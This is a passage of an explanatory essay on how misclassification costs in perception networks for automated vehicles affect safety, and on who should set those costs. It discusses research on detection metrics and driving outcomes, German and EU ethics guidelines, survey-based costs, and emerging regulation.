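Context weights of this kind would also leave the cost-based decision rule unchanged, because they multiply every cost at a pixel by the same number. Context can affect the labels only if it changes the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. For instance, a lorry close behind makes an unnecessary emergency stop more dangerous without making a missed pedestrian less dangerous.

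Such weights have an effect in training. *Navigation-Oriented Scene Understanding for Robotic Autonomy* (2021) used a loss that gives more weight to pixels that are nearby and away from object borders. Recall and precision for obstacles improved, although both scores were also weighted towards safety-critical areas.

### From a wrong label to a collision

Even with perfect context weights, a cost would describe an error in only one camera image, and a car has several chances to correct that error. Lidar and radar can help, as can tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame and can fill a short gap in detection or discard a false detection that appears only once. The planner may also already be slowing the car for another reason, such as a traffic light.

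*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) shows that when a planner chooses the action with the highest expected utility, a perception error changes its decision only if the error changes how two actions compare. An error can also favour the correct action. If the car should brake, for example, an error that makes a pedestrian seem closer than they are strengthens the case for braking. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) turns this idea into a score by weighting errors according to how strongly each road user influences the planned path.

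Whether perception scores predict how a car drives is therefore an empirical question. The best evidence comes from Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained 16 lidar-based detectors and tested each in the same driving system on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. They correlated detection scores with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines route progress, collisions and traffic violations.

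| Detection score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the end of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The signs are omitted because better detection goes with fewer collisions. Average precision, the standard score in detection, combines precision and recall over many confidence thresholds and treats all objects alike. The nuScenes score also accounts for errors in position, size, heading and speed.

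Unweighted average precision already correlated well with collisions here, which is evidence against the view that unweighted metrics reveal little about safety. Weighting objects by their closeness to the car raised that correlation to 0.955 but lowered the correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that such weights favour cars that drive defensively, which complete less of their routes. A cost matrix that heavily penalises missed pedestrians could have the same effect.

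The experiment's design favored detection scores. Schreier and colleagues calculated the scores on recordings of the same drives in which they counted collisions, whereas a developer normally has a separate dataset. Half the detectors were copies saved midway through training, which may have widened the differences in quality and made them easier to predict. With only 16 detectors, the true value behind the measured correlation of 0.805 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, so the order of the top two rows is uncertain. The experiment also used a single planner, which received an object only after the tracker had followed it for four consecutive frames, so brief phantom detections never reached it.

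Nobody seems to have done the same for segmentation networks, let alone for severity-weighted scores. In the closest study, *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated car to drive from label maps. The car completed 50% of its trips with 14 classes and 6,400 finely labelled images, and 58% with six classes and 1,600 coarsely labelled images. The six classes were road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, red light and green light, and everything else was treated as background.

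The coarse version drew each pedestrian and vehicle as a filled rectangle, so it got most outlines wrong, but the car drove no worse. Thin errors along outlines and confusions between buildings and trees therefore did little or no harm to this car's driving. When Behl and colleagues gave the car perfect label maps, cutting the classes from 14 to six slightly raised its success rate, but cutting them to five caused many failures. They trained a new driving network for each type of label map, so the network could adapt to the rectangles. A car whose network was already trained might cope less well with a sudden change.

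In Schreier and colleagues' results, the scores based on the planner had the weakest correlations with collisions, although they should come closest to what matters. The reason may be that they measure the distance between the path planned from perfect information and the path planned from the detector's output. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) similarly found that the distance between a planner's path and the recorded one had no significant correlation with how well the car drove in simulation (−0.36). A composite score that checks for collisions and progress, among other things, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. A distance in metres, like a count of wrong pixels, treats errors of the same size as equally harmful, even though half a metre of deviation that is harmless on an empty road can be fatal next to a cyclist.

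## Who should set the costs?

Data on speeds, distances and injuries can narrow the costs down, but someone still has to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one missed pedestrian. Chan and colleagues name some candidates: the engineer, the company, a philosopher with a doctorate in ethics, standards bodies, politicians, judges and the public.

Chan and colleagues argue that nobody can avoid the decision, because not setting the costs means using equal ones. They say that none of the German, European or international ethics guidelines for automated driving explicitly mentions this problem.

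### Is the default really a choice?

An engineer could reply that equal costs are only a placeholder, that the camera model should be as accurate as possible, and that the rest of the car handles safety.

Two of Chan's co-authors work for Volkswagen and its software company Cariad, and the paper's section on the industry's view partly supports this reply. Safety always concerns the whole system, and the planner can make up for some perception errors. But the section concludes that developers should work out what they need from perception within the whole system, not that equal costs are fine. It suggests that survey-based costs could be part of the design process once the survey's questions are clearer. It also suggests asking people what they themselves see in a street scene, instead of what they expect the car to see.

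Whether the engineer's reply holds depends on what the camera model sends to the planner. If the planner receives all the probabilities, it can respond to a 40% chance of a person, and the label map hardly matters. But the planner then needs its own trade-off between hitting someone and stopping for nothing, so the costs have only moved to the planner. If the planner receives just the label map, the 40% is lost, and the car depends on another sensor or a later frame to detect the person. A developer could swap the cost matrix and check whether the car drives differently; if it doesn't, equal costs are harmless in that car.

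An engineer who uses equal costs because the right ratio is unknown is still choosing a ratio of 1, which is as definite as a ratio of 30 and which few people would defend. People can improve on equal costs without agreeing on an exact ratio. Suppose they agree only that missing a person is at least twice as bad as a false alarm. With a ratio of 2, the threshold for reporting a person instead of road falls from 50% to 33%, so the only pixels that change are those with probabilities in between. If the probabilities are accurate, reporting a person at those pixels has the lower expected cost for any true ratio of 2 or more.

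### Engineers and ethicists

Engineers have the best practical claim to set the costs. They know which confusions their network makes, and they can test a matrix on thousands of images before anyone drives with it. Such a test could have shown them, for instance, that using the egoistic matrix of 2019 sometimes produces the label "building" where the network's only candidates are a person and a car.

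But engineers have no public mandate, and their employers' incentives favor passengers over pedestrians. Passengers notice needless stops, and a pedestrian whom the car overlooks usually isn't a customer. Chan and colleagues add that companies may not listen to engineers who raise ethical concerns.

Needless stops also matter morally. As Chan and colleagues point out, a car that brakes all the time would never come into use, so it couldn't prevent any accidents. This is a fair point, but a company could use it to justify almost any reduction in caution.

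A moral philosopher could derive the costs from a theory, but ethicists don't agree on which theory is right. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences might set each cost to the expected harm. Others would reject the exercise. Chan and colleagues noted in 2019 that some ethical schools refuse to weigh lives at all.

Costs based on expected harm can also have perverse effects. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter in the book *Autonomes Fahren*, repeats an example from Goodall. A car that minimises harm would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmeted rider is more likely to survive. This would discourage people from wearing helmets. A cost matrix could have a similar effect if it had separate classes for the two riders, because a lower cost for missing the helmeted rider would make the car miss that rider more often. The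 chapter rejects a single cost function as the whole of a car's ethics, but keeps costs as a useful part of the control software.

### The German rules of 2017

In 2016, the German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, consumer and motoring representatives, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Chan and colleagues apply several of them to the cost matrix.

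Under rule 7, a car in an unavoidable emergency must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers might implement this with strongly asymmetric costs that rank people far above everything else. The egoistic matrix clearly violates the rule because it puts buildings ahead of people.

Rule 7 doesn't supply a number, though. Read literally, it makes injury infinitely worse than damage, and an infinite cost for missing a person would lower the threshold for reporting one to 0%. Segmentation networks normally give every class at least a tiny probability, so every pixel would be labelled "person" and the car would never move. Chan and colleagues make a related complaint about rule 5, under which cars should pose "as little risk as possible" to vulnerable road users. They say this sounds like minimising one quantity, when developers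 have to balance several.

Street classes also don't divide neatly into people and property. A bus has people in it, and hitting a wall can injure the car's passengers. In the Wuppertal survey, participants in the passenger role gave 1.7 times as high a cost to mistaking a traffic light or sign for a vehicle as to mistaking a human for one. For outsiders, the factor was 1.6. A car that misses a red light can kill someone, so these costs don't necessarily breach rule 7, though they appear to.

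The Ethics Commission had similar doubts. Its examples are a damaged road tanker that spills oil and a collision that brings down a region's power grid. It kept the rule anyway because the rule is technically feasible and should prevent the most harm in most cases. It also wants cars to put protecting highly developed animals ahead of avoiding simple property damage when no person is at risk. A matrix for the Cityscapes classes can't include this priority because the benchmark has no class for animals.

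Under Rule 9, a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish people by features such as age or gender, or offset victims against one another, although "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". A Cityscapes matrix can't distinguish people by age because it has the same entry for every person.

The commission makes this exception because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but beforehand is in the interest of everyone, even those it later harms. The comparison holds only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

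Probably no cost matrix meets that condition exactly. A lower threshold for people mainly protects pedestrians, while the additional emergency stops endanger passengers and the drivers behind. Children and people without a car walk far more than others, so they benefit more from the lower threshold, even if everyone is sometimes a pedestrian and sometimes a passenger. The commission's reasoning permits setting costs in advance to reduce injuries, but it is less clear whether it permits a matrix that helps one group much more than another.

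### Redistributing risk

The experts who advised the European Commission were more willing to help a specific group of road users. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) compare the harm each group suffers with the time it spends on the road. If cyclists suffer far more than their share of deaths, policymakers could require manufacturers to show how their cars reduce this disparity, for example by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more space. The experts see this as correcting an existing inequality, not as valuing cyclists' safety more highly.

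They set three conditions. The car must be able to recognise the group reliably, the group's harm relative to its time on the road must be high, and the total harm to any other group must not rise above its current level.

An invented example shows how the principles differ. Car occupants spend ten times as many hours on the road as pedestrians, and a city can choose between three cost matrices that would lead to the following yearly injuries.

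| | Pedestrians | Car occupants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Matrix A | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Matrix B | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Matrix C | 20 | 120 | 140 |

People who agree on every number in the table could still choose different matrices. Someone who only wants the fewest injuries would choose matrix C, but more occupants would be injured under C than today, which violates Bonnefon and colleagues' last condition. Matrix B satisfies that condition and reduces pedestrians' risk per hour from ten times the occupants' risk to five times. Matrix A fits the German commission's reasoning best because it lowers everyone's risk by a fifth, although pedestrians would still face ten times the occupants' risk.

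Protecting a vulnerable group also requires a class for it. Bonnefon and colleagues mention wheelchair users, whom Cityscapes labels as riders along with cyclists and skateboarders, and visually impaired people, whom it labels as persons. Chan and colleagues therefore consider the choice of classes a moral decision too. A separate class for children, for example, would let cars slow down near them, as Bonnefon and colleagues propose, but it would also let the software distinguish by age in a crash, which rule 9 forbids.

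### Choosing in advance and judging afterwards

Chan and colleagues treat choosing a cost matrix and judging an accident as separate assessments. The person choosing the matrix decides how to treat probabilities across millions of images without knowing who will appear in them, whereas someone judging an accident looks at particular people and what happened to them.

Suppose a developer makes missing a person 30 times as costly as a false alarm, so the network reports a person instead of road when the probability of a person is above about 3%. The car then hits a pedestrian to whom the network had given a probability of only 2%. With a ratio of 50, the network would have reported the pedestrian. But it would also have reported a person at every other pixel with a probability between 2% and 3%, and if the probabilities are accurate, 97 or 98 out of 100 such pixels don't show one. One such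 accident doesn't prove that 30 was the wrong ratio, though a large number might. Under rule 8, the German commission recommends an independent public agency to learn from accidents systematically.

How much the accidents matter in judging the cost matrix depends on one's moral theory. Someone who judges by consequences would evaluate the matrix largely by the accidents that result. People who hold other theories can judge the matrix and the accidents separately, and might reject a matrix that saves lives overall because of how it treats some people.

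Both expert groups judge manufacturers by what they did beforehand. The German commission compares driving software to an airbag. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, that is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise the risk. Bonnefon and colleagues consider a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash acceptable by default if the car had followed the group's principles until then and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation.

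### Trolley problems and the Moral Machine

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers disagree about how useful this thought experiment is for thinking about self-driving cars.

Chan and colleagues argue that software needs a decision rule before it can label a single pixel, so the objection that cars hardly ever face such a choice doesn't apply to cost matrices. In their test, moving away from equal costs mattered more than whose survey answers were used. The software overlooked at least 138 fewer people with any survey group's matrix than with equal costs, while the counts for the groups differed by at most 73.

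The other objection is that the bystander knows exactly what will happen, while a developer has only probabilities. Chan and colleagues accept that this limits what a survey can show, since people find it hard to reason about probabilities. Manufacturers may also have special duties, such as protecting their passengers.

The largest survey on trolley problems is the Moral Machine experiment, which collected over 40 million decisions from more than two million people in over 200 countries. In some questions, participants chose whether a car should spare athletes or overweight people, and executives or homeless people. Chan and colleagues note that merely building such distinctions into a car's software might violate human rights. Their own survey avoids this problem because its participants compared only broad groups such as humans, vehicles and signs.

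The regional differences that the Moral Machine found are still a reason for caution. If views on confusion costs also differ between countries, people elsewhere may not accept a matrix from a survey of mostly young people in one part of Germany. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows yet whether such differences would appear with their more realistic questions.

### Should the majority decide?

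A survey gives the people who bear the risks a say in the costs, and it may increase public trust. But something isn't right just because most people feel it is. If each region follows its own intuitions, the same treatment of pedestrians would count as right in one country and wrong in another. Following the majority everywhere may systematically disadvantage vulnerable minorities. Chan and colleagues also warn that groups could manipulate a survey.

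The average also depends on who takes part. Of the roughly 510 Wuppertal participants who named their main means of transport, 45 walked and 28 cycled, together 14%. The 232 who used public transport presumably walk a fair amount too, but the people most exposed to cars had little influence on the average. Weighting the answers by time spent on foot or on a bicycle would give them more influence, though someone would have to choose the weights.

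Bonnefon and colleagues want "inclusive deliberation", which is more than a poll. People who deliberate can hear arguments, learn about consequences and change their minds. The Wuppertal participants had little chance to do any of this while setting 50 sliders.

A survey may be most useful for finding out where people agree. The average costs given by passengers, outsiders, women and men all imply a threshold below 50% for reporting a human instead of road, sidewalk, a building or a sign. The highest threshold implied by any group is 12% for road, 30% for sidewalk, 30% for a building and 46% for a sign. Lowering the thresholds from 50% to these values would not go below any group's threshold, so it would reduce the expected cost by each group's own standards, at least where only two classes are in question. For vehicles and bicycles, the passengers' costs leave the threshold at 50%, and the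 other groups' costs raise it, to as much as 70% for outsiders. These are averages, so individuals may still object.

### Leaving it to the passenger

Another proposal is to let passengers decide. Chan and colleagues describe the tunnel problem, in which a child runs in front of a car at the entrance to a tunnel. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. The philosopher Jason Millar compares this to end-of-life care, where doctors need the patient's informed consent, and argues that engineers shouldn't make such a personal decision for someone else.

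The German commission has a similar worry about a car that must drive either off a cliff or into a group of children. Even if the programmer makes the right decision, they are still making it for the passenger, whose life is at stake.

But the patient in Millar's comparison decides only about their own life, while the passenger would also decide about the life of a child who never consented. Under rule 9, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't, which counts against a matrix that puts passengers first. The commission also holds that passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves, so it doesn't support a matrix that always puts them last either.

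Chan and colleagues cite Bonnefon and colleagues' Recommendation 8, on user choice and informed consent, to support asking people. This is weak support because the recommendation is about personal data, and is meant to give passengers more control over what a mobility company learns about them, not over whom the car detects.

Passengers could perhaps make limited choices, such as a slower ride with more distance from cyclists. Letting them freely choose the cost matrix would be much harder to justify, and developers would have to test the car with every matrix on offer.

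### What regulators require

Regulators can set one standard for all manufacturers, including those that would prefer fewer needless stops. The drawback of a fixed matrix is that the right costs depend on the rest of the car. A cost ratio that suits a car with only cameras might cause far too many stops in a car whose planner already brakes for anything the lidar detects.

The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles mostly cover the vehicle as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes detecting and classifying objects in the driving task, and lists "false/missed detection" as an example of a shortcoming that can create hazards. Its definition of operational safety doesn't distinguish a missed pedestrian from a missed traffic cone. Manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, defined as a higher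 overall risk to occupants and other road users than with a human driver. By that definition alone, matrix C in the example would pass because it has the lowest total, even though using it would injure more occupants than today.

The rules for automated valet parking are more specific. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object in the car's path, for instance behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The car must stop, then continue once they remove the object. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

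This tests for the most dangerous error directly, without a cost matrix. The car must avoid hitting any road user or obstacle in its way, whatever its class, which is realistic at speeds up to 30 km/h. But the manufacturer specifies the object its own system must detect, so how well the test protects small children depends on whether the authority accepts a larger object.

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. The safety case has to cover the entire driving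 task, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one of the two UN texts, lists simulations, track tests and road tests as sources of evidence.

The regulators chose not to use a single score. According to a March 2026 report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The law firm Sidley also notes, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, that the draft sets no single performance threshold. Such a rule gives manufacturers no obvious reason to submit costs by class, though they could include a cost matrix in their evidence.

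Technical standards might be a better place for such a requirement. In 2022, Chan and colleagues named two that were still in preparation, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083, and hoped that standards could give engineers instructions. They wanted the people writing such standards to consider both ethics guidelines and what the public expects.

A regulator could make the costs public without prescribing them. Under rule 12, the German commission wants guidance on programming automated vehicles to be as transparent as possible and reviewed by an independent body. Manufacturers could publish the ratio of the cost of missing a person to the cost of a false alarm in their cost matrix. They could also show how many more people the car would detect, and how many more needless stops it would make, if that ratio were doubled.
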